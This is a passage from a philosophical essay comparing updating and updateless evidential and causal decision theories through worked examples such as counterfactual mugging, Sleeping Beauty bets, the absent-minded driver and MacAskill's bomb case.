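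Defenders of EDT have some grounds to reject the label "ostrich-like". According to Isaacs and Levinstein, Arif Ahmed reserves it for theories that would have people tamper with their own beliefs, for example by taking a pill that made everything seem fine, and EDT doesn't recommend that. Isaacs and Levinstein agree, but reply that John's payment is foolish whatever one calls it. They also concede that requiring choices to be ratifiable would plausibly stop him from paying, but they distrust this requirement because it sometimes rules out every option.

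Their argument is against the usual form of EDT, in which John first updates on the red light. Under updateless EDT, he compares policies from the standpoint he had before the first round. The chance of torture is then 0.5 whether or not he would pay, and a policy of paying costs him $1.09 on average, so he refuses. For John, as for the woman with the letter, conditioning on one's own policy causes trouble only after one has also conditioned on evidence that the policy helped to produce. Updateless EDT can still manage the news in other cases, since the smoking robots did so without having observed anything.

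## When the chooser may be inside the prediction

An agent who updates on hearing that the coin landed tails refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, because she then assigns heads probability zero. She is assuming that only someone in the tails branch hears the announcement. But a predictor could forecast her answer by simulating her with a copy that has the same experience and makes the same decision. In that case, she can't tell from being asked for $100 which branch she is in.

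### Counterfactual mugging with a simulation

Suppose the predictor asks the real agent for $100 after tails. After heads, it runs one simulation in which the coin appears to have landed tails, and asks the simulated agent for $100. If she pays, it gives the real agent $10,000. An agent who hears the request can't tell which of the two she is. Each branch contains one request, so heads and tails are still equally likely:

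- V(pay | request) = 0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × (−100) = 4,950
- V(refuse | request) = 0

An updateless agent calculates the same figures from the prior, but this agent has updated on everything she observed. CDT also recommends paying, because if she is the simulated agent, her answer causes the predictor to hand over the money.

The calculation needs four assumptions:

- The predictor runs a simulation that has the same evidence as the real agent. If it scans her brain instead, nobody hears the request after heads, and paying is worth −100 again.
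- She doesn't treat the announcement of tails as proof. The simulated agent hears it after heads, so an agent who simply believes it will conclude that she is real.
- There is one simulation after heads and none after tails.
- The simulated agent cares about the real agent's money. If she cares only about herself and stops existing once she has answered, paying is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−100) = −50.

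She can have reason to pay without being sure that the predictor uses simulations. Suppose her initial probability that it does is s. Heads then leads to a request with probability s, and tails always does, so the probability of heads given the request is s/(1 + s). Paying has higher expected utility than refusing when this probability is above 1/101, which is the case when s is above 0.01.

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider a causal theorist who faces Newcomb's problem and thinks she is equally likely to be the real agent or the predictor's simulation. If she is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the closed box. If she is real, one-boxing costs her $1,000. The expected gain from one-boxing is therefore 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500, and one-boxing is better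 whenever her probability of being the simulation is above 1/1,001.

Seeing the money needn't change the answer. Suppose a perfect predictor simulates the agent to test how she responds to a full transparent box. An agent who sees a full box may then be the simulation. Under EDT, taking only the large box is worth $1,000,000 to the real agent. If she takes both, she must be the simulation, and the real agent will find only the $1,000.

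### A second simulation

Now suppose the predictor asks for $101 after tails and pays only $100 after heads. As a policy, paying is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 101 = −0.50, so she should refuse. But suppose the predictor runs two simulations after heads, both of which always give the same answer. If the agent thinks she is equally likely to be any of the three who might hear the request, the probability that she is in a simulation is 2/3:

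V(pay | request) = 2/3 × 100 − 1/3 × 101 = 33

She pays and loses an average of 50 cents a game. The second simulation doubled the weight of heads relative to tails, but heads still brings only one $100 reward.

A causal theorist with the same credence of 2/3 may avoid the mistake, depending on how the predictor uses the simulations. If it picks one at random and goes by that answer, each simulated agent's answer is responsible for only $50 on average. Paying is then worth 2/3 × 50 − 1/3 × 101, or about −0.33, so she refuses. If the predictor requires both simulations to pay, her choice depends on what she expects the other simulation to do. She refuses if she expects it to refuse, because her own payment would achieve nothing, but pays if she expects it to pay, because her answer would then decide the whole $100. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling, although refusing is the best policy.

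### Three rules for updating on "I observe this"

The figure of 2/3 came from counting how many times the request occurs. Whether that is the right way to update is a question about self-locating evidence, which is evidence about one's own place in the world as well as about what the world contains. DiGiovanni, in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), compares three rules. A world, in these rules, is a complete description of what happens that doesn't specify which person in it is you. Let N(w) be the number of observations that anyone makes in world w, and let Nₑ(w) be the number of them that are observations of e. The rules multiply the prior probability of each world by different factors, then rescale the results to sum to 1:

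| Rule | Factor for world w |
|---|---|
| Self-indication assumption (SIA) | Nₑ(w) |
| Self-sampling with a wide reference class | Nₑ(w) / N(w) |
| Self-sampling with a minimal reference class | 1 if e occurs in w at all, otherwise 0 |

A reference class is the set of observations from which an agent treats her own as a random draw. The wide class contains every observation anyone makes. The minimal class contains only observations just like hers, so under the minimal rule she learns only that at least one such observation occurs. The two views about John and his red light are examples of SIA and the minimal rule.

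For the two muggings, suppose that the only observations are the requests and, after heads, the real agent's learning how the coin landed. The rules then give these results under EDT:

| | SIA | Wide class | Minimal class |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulation, $10,000 reward: P(heads) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Value of paying $100 | 4,950 | 3,267 | 4,950 |
| Two simulations, $100 reward: P(heads) | 2/3 | 2/5 | 1/2 |
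| Value of paying $101 | 33 | −20.60 | −0.50 |

The minimal rule gives the value of the policy in both cases. The wide rule's result depends on what else happens in each world. If both worlds also contain thousands of unrelated observations, their total numbers of observations are almost equal, and the wide rule gives nearly the same probabilities as SIA.

### Sleeping Beauty's bets

The rules differ in the same way on the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after erasing her memory of Monday. When she wakes, the probability of tails is 2/3 under SIA and 1/2 under the minimal rule. Philosophers who accept these answers are called thirders and halfers, after the probability they give to heads.

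The philosopher Briggs used this case in 2010 to construct a Dutch book from two bets. DiGiovanni describes a version in which each bet includes a small margin in Beauty's favour. With a margin of 10 cents, she is offered one bet on Sunday and the other each time she wakes:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | +15.20 | −14.90 |
| Waking bet | −19.90 | +5.10 on each day |
| Total if she accepts everything | −4.70 | −4.70 |

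As the margin shrinks, the total loss approaches $5. Sunday's bet is worth 0.5 × 15.20 − 0.5 × 14.90 = 0.15 under any of the rules, so she accepts it. When she wakes, an EDT agent knows that she will make the same choice on both days if the coin landed tails. Accepting therefore wins $10.20 after tails:

- SIA: 1/3 × (−19.90) + 2/3 × 10.20 ≈ 0.17
- Minimal class: 1/2 × (−19.90) + 1/2 × 10.20 = −4.85

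Under SIA she accepts and is certain to lose $4.70 overall, while under the minimal rule she declines. With a wide class, she declines if her awakenings are the only observations, because tails then also has a probability of 1/2. But if each world contains at least 39 other observations, the probability of tails is close enough to 2/3 that she accepts.

SIA doesn't cause this loss by itself. A causal theorist who uses it counts only the $5.10 she can win today, so the waking bet is worth 1/3 × (−19.90) + 2/3 × 5.10 ≈ −3.23 to her, and she declines. An evidential theorist who uses SIA counts the second awakening twice, as the woman in the white room does.

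*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) has a simpler example of this double counting, without a bet on Sunday. Each time Beauty wakes, she chooses Left or Right. Left pays $5 if the coin landed heads, and Right pays $2 if it landed tails. Under the prior, choosing Left every time is worth 0.5 × $5 = $2.50, and choosing Right every time is worth 0.5 × 2 × $2 = $2. If an EDT agent uses SIA instead of the prior, she compares 1/3 × $5 ≈ $1.67 with 2/3 × 2 × $2 ≈ $2.67 and chooses Right.

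Reducing Left's payment to $3 makes Right the better policy, and shows that a different combination can also fail:

| | Left pays $5: Left / Right | Left pays $3: Left / Right |
|---|---|---|
| Policy under the prior | 2.50 / 2.00 | 1.50 / 2.00 |
| EDT with SIA | 1.67 / 2.67 | 1.00 / 2.67 |
| EDT with the minimal rule | 2.50 / 2.00 | 1.50 / 2.00 |
| CDT with SIA | 1.67 / 1.33 | 1.00 / 1.33 |
| CDT with the minimal rule | 2.50 / 1.00 | 1.50 / 1.00 |

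EDT with the minimal rule and CDT with SIA choose the better policy in both cases. EDT with SIA chooses the wrong policy in the first case because it counts the extra awakening twice. CDT with the minimal rule chooses the wrong policy in the second because it doesn't count the extra awakening at all.

But the minimal rule can have strange consequences for belief. DiGiovanni quotes an example by Paul Christiano in which someone thinks a mathematical claim is 50% likely to be true, and then a 99% reliable calculator displays "true". Christiano thinks she should clearly bet as if the claim were 99% likely. To extend this example to copies, suppose 100 people use such calculators, care only about the group's total winnings, and make the same choice whenever they see the same answer. If the claim is true, 99 of them see "true", and if it is false, one does.

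An EDT agent who uses SIA and sees "true" gives the claim a probability of 0.99. She also thinks her choice settles 99 bets if the claim is true and only one if it is false, so she would risk up to 99 × 99 = $9,801 to win $1. A policy of taking the bet is worthwhile only for stakes up to $99. With the minimal rule, she would think the claim only 50% likely, because somebody sees "true" either way. She would still risk the right amount, but only because her choice settles 99 bets if the claim is true.

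### When the minimal rule gives the best policy

Building on earlier work by the economists Piccione and Rubinstein, Oesterheld and Conitzer worked out a general explanation for the success of EDT with the minimal rule. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) restates and proves it. The paper calls the minimal rule "generalized double halving" and SIA "generalized thirding".

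Suppose the agent will do the same thing every time she observes e. Under the minimal rule, the value of doing a is:

V(a | e) = Σ U(w) × P(w | she does a whenever she observes e) / P(e occurs)

The sum covers only worlds in which e occurs at least once. What she does after observing e can't affect whether it ever occurs, so the denominator is the same for every action. In the worlds the sum leaves out, she never gets to do a, so their contribution to the value of the policy doesn't depend on a. The action with the highest V is therefore also the best policy for e under the prior, given what she does after other observations.

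That last qualification matters if she could make more than one observation. Suppose two copies of an agent receive different numbers. They win $10 if both choose A, $1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. If each expects the other to choose B, neither can do better by switching to A, so they may both choose B and win only $1. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the best policy always makes the best choice after each observation, given the rest of the policy. A policy that does this is guaranteed to be the best one only if there is just one observation after which she has to choose.

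The result also requires her to act alike exactly when she has the same evidence. The white and black rooms from Conitzer (2015) break this condition because they differ only in symmetrical ways. For example, suppose one outcome of a coin toss leads to a single awakening in a room of random colour, and the other to one awakening in a room of each colour. She then wakes in a white room with probability 1/2 after the first outcome and 1 after the second, so even the minimal rule gives the second outcome a probability of 2/3 when she sees white. If her choice in a white room is also evidence of what she does in a black one, she again counts the extra awakening twice.

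Finally, DiGiovanni points out that she must care about the payoffs of everyone who shares her evidence as much as her own. The same assumption led the simulated agent to pay so that the real one would benefit.

### Causal reasoning with SIA

The other successful pairing, CDT with SIA, has a weaker guarantee, which Cooper and colleagues state for problems where every correlation comes from exact copies. The best policy is always ratifiable, but worse policies can be too. A policy is ratifiable here if an agent who expects to follow it at every other decision point has no reason to depart from it at the current one.

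Their example of a 75% accurate predictor shows why SIA suits CDT. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor tosses a coin. After heads, it decides at random whether to fill the closed box, and after tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation one-boxes. The agent makes one choice after heads and two after tails, as in Sleeping Beauty. A thirder therefore has a 1/3 chance of being the simulation, and a halfer has a 1/4 chance. With the usual amounts, both one-box under CDT.

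If the open box holds $400,000, they disagree. One-boxing is worth $750,000 as a policy, compared with 0.25 × 1,000,000 + 400,000 = $650,000 for two-boxing. Under CDT, the advantage of one-boxing is:

- Thirder: 1/3 × 1,000,000 − 2/3 × 400,000 ≈ 66,667
- Halfer: 1/4 × 1,000,000 − 3/4 × 400,000 = −50,000

Only the thirder chooses the better policy. The agent makes 1.5 choices on average, and 1.5 × $66,667 is $100,000, the difference between the two policies. Tewolde and colleagues prove more generally that the causal score with SIA, multiplied by the expected number of times the agent makes the observation, gives the effect on the policy's value of slightly increasing the probability of an action. Because the score only measures the effect of small changes, causal reasoning can settle on a policy that no small change would improve, even when a very different policy would be much better.

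In another of Cooper and colleagues' examples, a woman called Dorothea and her twin Theodora each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. Theodora chooses twice, with no memory of the first time, and has to cooperate both times for it to count. Each time, she behaves as if she had run three simulations of Dorothea, copying the majority with probability 5/6 and doing the opposite otherwise. A causal theorist who uses SIA would therefore put the chance that she is one of the six simulations, rather than the real Dorothea, at 6/7. The ratifiable probabilities of cooperating are:

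| Probability that Dorothea cooperates | Value of the policy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last is the best policy available, and the middle one is the worst. A small change from 0.36 in either direction has almost no effect, so the causal calculation gives her no reason to move.

Cooper and colleagues extend the method to predictors that don't run simulations, as long as their behaviour varies smoothly enough with the agent's probabilities. The method can fail when the behaviour jumps, for example if a predictor fills the box only for agents who are certain to one-box. They show that in some problems of this kind, no reasonable rule for self-locating beliefs always makes the best policy acceptable under CDT.

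### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's absent-minded driver shows how the same issues arise without a coin or a predictor. A driver will pass two exits that look the same, and when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. He can't plan to leave only at the second exit, but he can randomise. If he continues with probability q at each exit, his plan is worth:

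W(q) = (1 − q) × 0 + q(1 − q) × 4 + q² × 1 = 4q − 3q²

The best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3. Always continuing is worth only 1.

Suppose he adopts this plan and then arrives at an exit. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so SIA gives a probability of 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 3/5 that this is the first. If he is at the first exit, a new probability q is worth 4q − 3q². If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − q) + q = 4 − 3q. If he treats his choices at both exits as one choice, its value is:

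3/5 × (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3q) = 1.6 + 1.2q − 1.8q²

This is highest at q = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 for keeping to 2/3. But as a plan for the whole journey, continuing with probability 1/3 is worth only 1. Battigalli (1997) describes the paradox that Piccione and Rubinstein drew from such cases. The agent may not want to follow the plan that was best in advance, even though his preferences over outcomes never change.

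Switching to 1/3 makes him less likely to reach the second exit. The probability that he is at the first one therefore rises to 3/4, and he now prefers q = 1/2. If he keeps revising, he ends up at 4/9, which is worth about 1.19. An EDT agent who allows for how each possible q affects where he is likely to be settles on about 0.53 instead, which is worth about 1.28. Both values of q are worse than the original plan.

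The driver has no reason to change his plan if he holds his choice at the other exit fixed. If he is at the first exit and continues, he will then leave with probability 1/3 and continue with probability 2/3, for an average of 2. So:

- Continue: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6
- Leave: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6

Under CDT with SIA, the driver is indifferent between exiting and continuing, so he can keep randomising as he planned. The minimal rule also supports the original plan under EDT. Every possible journey includes at least one exit, so reaching an exit tells him nothing about which journey he is on, and his expected utility is still 4q − 3q².

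Tewolde and colleagues think problems like this are more realistic for software than for people, because a program may run in many places at once, or in someone else's simulation, without its copies sharing memories. They also show that, on standard assumptions about computational difficulty, policies that are ratifiable under CDT with SIA are easier to find than the best policy. This gives CDT with SIA some practical appeal despite its weaker guarantee.

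### DiGiovanni's defence

DiGiovanni disagrees with the many people who conclude from Beauty's bets that anyone who accepts EDT should reject SIA and the wide rule. If Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she has nothing to update on yet and can see that the two bets together lose money, so she will commit to accepting only the first. If she can't, her only choice when she wakes is whether to accept the second bet. She thinks tails is likely enough to make it worthwhile, and DiGiovanni doesn't see why a combination of bets she never got to choose should count against it. Whether she should care about that combination anyway is the same question an agent faces after seeing tails in counterfactual mugging.

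DiGiovanni also argues that the minimal rule fails by the standard its supporters use, because its success depends on the conditions above. In his example, you and nine other people close your eyes. A fair coin toss determines whether all ten of you get a red jacket or only one of you, chosen at random, does. Anyone with a red jacket can accept a deal that pays $5 if only one person has a red jacket and costs $1 if all ten do. You see that you have one. Suppose you care only about your own money.

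- Before the toss: 0.5 × 0.1 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.25
- Minimal rule: 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2
- SIA: 1/11 × 5 − 10/11 × 1 ≈ −0.45

Under the minimal rule you accept, because someone was going to have a red jacket either way. But judged from before the toss, accepting is a bad policy, and under SIA you correctly decline. DiGiovanni thinks something similar can happen even if you care about everyone, because people with the same evidence may still choose differently. Your choice then has less evidential weight than the number of people in your position would suggest, and the minimal rule doesn't correct for this.

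DiGiovanni has a more basic objection to choosing a rule for its effects on betting. If EDT should go with the minimal rule and CDT with SIA, then someone who becomes more confident in CDT should also become more confident that Beauty's coin landed tails. Her probability might also have to depend on how selfish she is. He finds this "bizarrely ad hoc", since her theory of choice and her values aren't evidence about the coin. One commenter agreed that it was bizarre but took it as a sign that something in the combination of EDT and updating must be wrong.

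DiGiovanni offers a separate argument for the wide rule and SIA. If the world is w, the probability that I observe e is the probability that I exist in w multiplied by the probability that I am one of the people who observe e there. If I am equally likely to be any observer in w, the second factor is Nₑ(w) / N(w). If I was certain to exist in any world that could contain me, this gives the wide rule. If my chance of existing was proportional to the number of observers, N(w) cancels and this gives SIA. A supporter of the minimal rule can reject the first step, because she thinks she was never a random draw from the observers and could only have been the person she is.

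This argument doesn't establish which rule is correct, since it is hard to say how likely anyone was to exist. But DiGiovanni's objection to settling the question with bets is convincing. The sure loss comes from counting the second awakening in both the probability and the payoff. Removing it from either one prevents the loss, so the loss doesn't show that the probability is wrong. Beauty could also think tails is 2/3 likely and still decline the waking bet if she followed updateless EDT, which would use the prior chance of 1/2.

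## Whether to keep to the plan once the evidence is in

An updateless agent can keep her beliefs up to date and still act on her earlier probabilities. This section is about whether she has a good reason to do so.

Both sides agree on the sums for counterfactual mugging. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 more than a policy of refusing. After tails, paying costs $100 and brings in nothing. They also agree that an agent who hears of the game in advance should commit to paying if she can. They disagree about an agent who made no commitment and first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails.

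### Wanting one's later self to pay

Before the toss, an EDT agent would pay up to $4,950 for a device that forced her to hand over the $100 after tails. She needs it only because she knows she will change her mind. An updateless agent does not need it. Supporters of updateless choice count this in its favour because they think a good decision rule should be reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent who follows the rule would choose to keep it if she asked herself which rule to follow.

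*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) examines when agents keep their properties over time. Earlier research looked at agents that must prove their actions meet some criterion. Löb's theorem was an obstacle to this approach because it limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability. *Understanding Trust* instead considers agents that maximise expected utility, and sketches results for several versions of updateless decision theory.

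Reflective consistency can't settle the dispute by itself, because a bad rule can also be reflectively consistent. For example, someone whose rule is to refuse every offer, including offers of a better rule, would keep that rule.

An EDT agent can also make herself consistent from now on. DiGiovanni, who defends updating in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, thinks that an agent who can rewrite her decision rule should become updateless relative to the probabilities she has at that moment. She would then pay any future mugger, but would still refuse one who had already shown her tails, because the change doesn't require her to set aside what she already knows.

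A commenter found this odd because, if agents generally stopped updating when they could, nearly all later agents would descend from ones that had, and hardly anyone would follow the supposedly correct rule. DiGiovanni replied that those agents, unlike him, had predecessors who bound them.

Schwarz reports a case in which some forms of CDT make a plan for a sequence of choices rational to choose but not rational to carry out, even though the agent learns nothing relevant about the world along the way. Giving up updating would therefore not remove every conflict between plans and actions.

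### Average winnings

Suppose 2,000 people each play once. 1,000 of them would pay and 1,000 would refuse, and half of each group gets heads. The payers gain $4,950 on average and the refusers gain nothing. But among the people who get tails, the payers lose $100 each and the refusers lose nothing.

In the comments on *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz says that average success across a population isn't an adequate test of a theory. He thinks a better test is how well its followers do in a wide range of decision problems, however they came to face them. He admits that he can't prove this. His opponents can't prove their view either, because the average of $4,950 includes the people who got heads, and the two sides disagree about whether heads should matter to someone who has seen tails.

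In *Coherent Care* (2026), Demski tries to justify the wider average by asking what a decision problem is. He calls an agent's beliefs and options at one moment a decision point. He defines a decision problem as a process that takes in a way of making decisions, consults it at one or more decision points, and produces a world. We can then test different ways of making decisions by putting each through the process and comparing the average results. In counterfactual mugging, the process includes a fair coin, so the 50% chance of heads is part of the problem.

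His argument depends on letting the predictor consult the agent about observations she may never really make. One could instead require any agent the predictor imagines to have accurate beliefs. An imagined agent would then have to know that she might be imaginary, which could give an updating agent a reason to pay, as in the version of the mugging with a simulation. Demski thinks the more permissive definition captures more problems, but he acknowledges that the two may be equally general.

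He also concedes that updateless choice has a drawback. To find the best policy for a problem, an updateless agent needs a prior that matches the process that generated the problem, and nothing in her situation provides one. An EDT agent needs only her current probabilities.

The test would be useless if any problem counted. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) describes a hypothetical government that tortures everyone who believes FDT. A commenter replied that such a government could be invented for any theory, and that FDT's supporters claim only that it wins in "fair" problems, such as Parfit's hitchhiker. Yudkowsky and Soares roughly define a fair problem as one where the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in it. Schwarz objects that a causal theorist won't accept Newcomb's problem as fair in this sense, because the payoff also depends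 on what is in the closed box, which the agent can't control.

### Decision points that work against each other

Demski's other argument in *Coherent Care* starts from the idea that things belong to one agent because they serve related purposes. A chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats, its heart pumps its blood, and it looks for food. Demski thinks the same is true of an agent's decisions, so good advice shouldn't set them against each other. An EDT agent's decisions conflict in this way when she buys a device to restrain her later self.

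Demski suggests that an agent's decision points are in conflict if some other way of choosing would be a Pareto improvement for them, meaning that it would be better for at least one of them and worse for none.

This principle doesn't require anyone to pay in counterfactual mugging. The agent makes only one decision, after the coin lands tails, and refusing is then $100 better by her updated preferences. If we also count her preferences before the toss, neither policy is a Pareto improvement on the other, because her earlier self does better if she pays and her later self does worse.

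Demski also sketches a version for an agent who may be unsure what she ought to care about. She sorts the possible worlds into groups, and a policy is acceptable if no other policy is better for one group without being worse for another. If heads and tails belong to the same group, she adds up their utilities, weighted by the prior, and pays. If they belong to different groups, paying gives the heads group 10,000 and the tails group −100, while refusing gives both 0, so both policies are acceptable. Demski accepts that an agent may refuse to pay if she cares only about the real world and thinks the toss result partly determines her values. He says the details still need work.

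His argument therefore counts only against agents who care about the same things at every decision point but whose choices still undermine one another, so it is not a general case for keeping to the plan. Someone who refuses to pay can deny that she cares about the same things before and after the toss.

### What the agent can still choose

Defenders of updating start from the options an agent has when she decides. In *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, DiGiovanni compares his view of Beauty's bets to the claim that an agent should commit herself to paying the mugger if she can, but should refuse if she is "born into" the problem after tails. He says the other branch can be ignored because it doesn't exist. He grants that he can't refute someone who holds as a basic principle that choices should be best under some prior, but he sees no motivation for the principle once the agent no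 longer holds that prior.

Schwarz says much the same about blackmail. Suppose a secret would ruin you, and you can keep it safe by paying a blackmailer $1. He is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and you will never be in a similar situation again. If you were known to refuse such demands, he would probably have left you alone. But he has already made his demand, and as Schwarz puts it, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." Schwarz accepts that the disposition to refuse brings a benefit, but denies that this makes refusing rational for someone who can no longer get the benefit.

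He supports the point with a stranger case. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed the same decision theory. Suppose a happy life is worth 10, a miserable one 1, and not existing 0. The man already exists, so by his updated probabilities, having no children is worth 10 and having them is worth 1. But if his policy is certain to match his father's, a policy of having children is worth 1 and a policy of having none is worth 0, because under the second policy he would never have been born.

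Schwarz aimed this example at FDT, but updateless EDT gives the same advice if the prior leaves it uncertain whether the man exists. A commenter objected that the family can't always have reasoned this way, since the first ancestor would have had no such father. That objection matters less if the link between the father's choice and the son's is strong but imperfect. The example is awkward for updateless choice because a policy can have the highest expected utility under the prior even though everyone who follows it is miserable.

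### A bomb in plain sight

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), MacAskill proposes a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what each action will lead to should take the one with the best result. An agent who pays after tails violates this principle.

You must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box contains a bomb, which will burn you to death if you take that box. A predictor, long dead, put the bomb there because she forecast that you would take the right-hand box. If she had forecast that you would take the left-hand box, she would not have put the bomb in it. She makes a mistake once in 10²⁴ cases. Nobody else is alive, so you have no reputation to protect.

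Let D be the loss from burning to death, in dollars, and suppose the forecast concerns what you would do on seeing the bomb:

| | After seeing the bomb | As a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Go left | −D | about −D / 10²⁴ |
| Go right | −100 | about −100 |

Going left is the better policy if D is less than $10²⁶. An updateless agent who values her life at less than that takes the left-hand box and burns to death. MacAskill thinks this recommendation is worse than any that EDT or CDT gives.

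Demski replied in the comments that the recommendation is the best one according to the probabilities used to set up the case. The story includes the predictor's error rate, so it already refers to cases in which the bomb isn't there. He thinks anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind some way of putting agents into it, and that we should judge agents by how they do across everything that can result.

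MacAskill had anticipated an appeal to the prior and gave a simpler counterexample. Suppose you once thought you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but have now tried both and prefer hummus. He says that, going by your prior, you should choose avocado, which is absurd. But as Demski pointed out, an updateless agent takes the hummus. It compares policies, which can depend on what it learns. Suppose the prior chance that you prefer avocado is 0.6, your preferred sandwich is worth 10, and the other is worth 6. Always taking avocado has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4, while tasting both and taking the one you prefer is worth 10.

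A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* describes learning something as responding to it the way your past self would have wanted you to if it turned out to be true. On this view, rational choice takes into account other branches as well as the one you are in, so it may mean passing up the best action for your own branch.

The bomb case is harder to explain away than the sandwich case. Your past self would have wanted you to go left because you would almost certainly never see a bomb. But you do see one, and the policy of going left saves you $100 only in other cases. If you find it obvious that you should go right, you have a reason to reject the policy standard. Those who accept the standard will reply that the $100 savings were worth a one in 10²⁴ chance of a horrible death.

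### Whether the theories answer different questions

MacAskill thinks much of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish what makes an act right from how an agent should decide. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but players are more likely to win if they follow rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. Similarly, the right act might be the one with the highest expected utility even if agents do better by following some other rule.

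*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* proposes applying expected utility to acts, dispositions, rules and anything else we want to evaluate. In a prisoner's dilemma, a causal theorist can then say that defecting is the right act and that a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. The second claim may be true because other people can tell what sort of person you are, or because your past cooperation determines which opportunities you get. When a cooperator cooperates, she acts irrationally because of a disposition that was rational to have.

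Views of this kind are called compatibilist because they imply that updating and updateless theories can both be correct, since updating theories are about actions and updateless theories are about policies.

*Coherent Care* argues against this reconciliation. If we judge ways of making decisions by their average performance on a whole decision problem, an action is good when it belongs to the policy that does best, so actions and policies no longer have separate standards. Demski also thinks compatibilists overlook the shared purpose that makes a collection of decisions into one agent. Telling someone that she should be a payer and that she shouldn't pay puts one part of her in conflict with another.

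A compatibilist can answer that a disposition that leads to bad acts is sometimes useful, just as a bad temper is sometimes useful to a negotiator. But compatibilism still takes a side on the question at the start of this section, which is what the agent should do after seeing tails. On this view, handing over the $100 is irrational.

Evaluating dispositions instead of acts doesn't produce the updateless answer either, unless we also change the probabilities. An agent who has seen tails gives heads probability zero, so she values the disposition to pay in this game at −100 and its absence at 0. The compatibilist has to evaluate the disposition from before the toss to conclude that a payer is the right sort of person to be, and an updating agent rejects that standpoint.

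### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

So far, only the agent's possible self in the heads branch has benefited from the agent's paying. In another version of the mugging, there is a possible benefit in every branch. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin and tells the agent the result. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks her for $100, then gives her $10,000 if she would have paid after the other result.

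| Policy | After heads | After tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after both | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Pay only after heads | −100 | 10,000 | 4,950 |
| Pay only after tails | 10,000 | −100 | 4,950 |
| Never pay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma because the agent's two possible selves are in the same position as the two suspects. Each saves $100 by refusing, whatever the other would do, but both do better if both pay than if both refuse. Demski's test for conflict now applies, since switching from never paying to always paying is a Pareto improvement. The agent can't dismiss the gain as part of a branch that doesn't exist, because she gets $9,900 in the branch she is in.

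Some people take this to show that an agent who considers only the branch she is in will do badly even in that branch, so we should evaluate policies instead of actions. But an EDT agent can also pay. Suppose the coin has landed heads. Let x be the probability that she would have paid after tails, given that she pays now, and let y be the same probability given that she refuses now. Then:

- V(pay | heads) = 10,000x − 100
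- V(refuse | heads) = 10,000y

She pays if x exceeds y by more than 0.01. This condition is easy to meet because whether the coin lands heads or tails is an irrelevant detail, so she would probably reason the same way after either. If x is 0.9 and y is 0.2, paying is worth 8,900 and refusing is worth 2,000. Even if the predictor is right only 90% of the time, the threshold rises only to 0.0125.

Here she considers only worlds in which the coin landed heads. Her choice is evidence about what she would have done after tails, and so about whether she will get $10,000 now. The problem resembles Newcomb's, with the money still to come. But in counterfactual mugging, after tails, nothing she learned about herself could bring her a reward, so an EDT agent can consistently pay in one problem and refuse in the other. CDT recommends refusing in both. If she treats the forecast as fixed, with probability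 q that the reward is coming, paying is worth 10,000q − 100 and refusing 10,000q.

The EDT agent also needs to think that she would probably do the same thing after heads and tails, without already knowing what that is. If she is certain that she would have paid after tails, x and y are both 1, so she refuses to pay in order to save $100.

One response is to make the requests unequal, so that the two situations are less alike. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 after heads and $200 after tails. An agent who would pay after either result still ends up with $9,900 or $9,800, but someone willing to pay $100 might not be willing to pay $200. If the two choices were completely unrelated, an EDT agent would refuse after either result and get nothing, while an updateless agent would still pay.

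Unequal requests probably don't weaken the connection enough. To pay, the EDT agent now has to think that paying raises the probability of payment on the other side by more than 0.01 after heads and 0.02 after tails. An agent willing to pay $100 for evidence of a $10,000 reward is very likely to pay $200 for it too.

A smaller reward makes a better test. If the predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands and gives only $101, payers always end up $1 richer. An EDT agent pays only if x exceeds y by more than 100/101, or about 0.990. She may think that, whether she pays or refuses now, there is a 2% chance she would have acted differently after the other result. The difference is then 0.96, so she refuses. An updateless agent pays because doing so guarantees a $1 gain.

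This version shows that an agent who updates can lose money in every branch when her choices aren't closely enough connected. It supports choosing a policy as a whole when all of the agent's possible selves would benefit, but it doesn't show that she should make a sacrifice after tails that benefits only her self in the heads branch.

### Updating as ceasing to care

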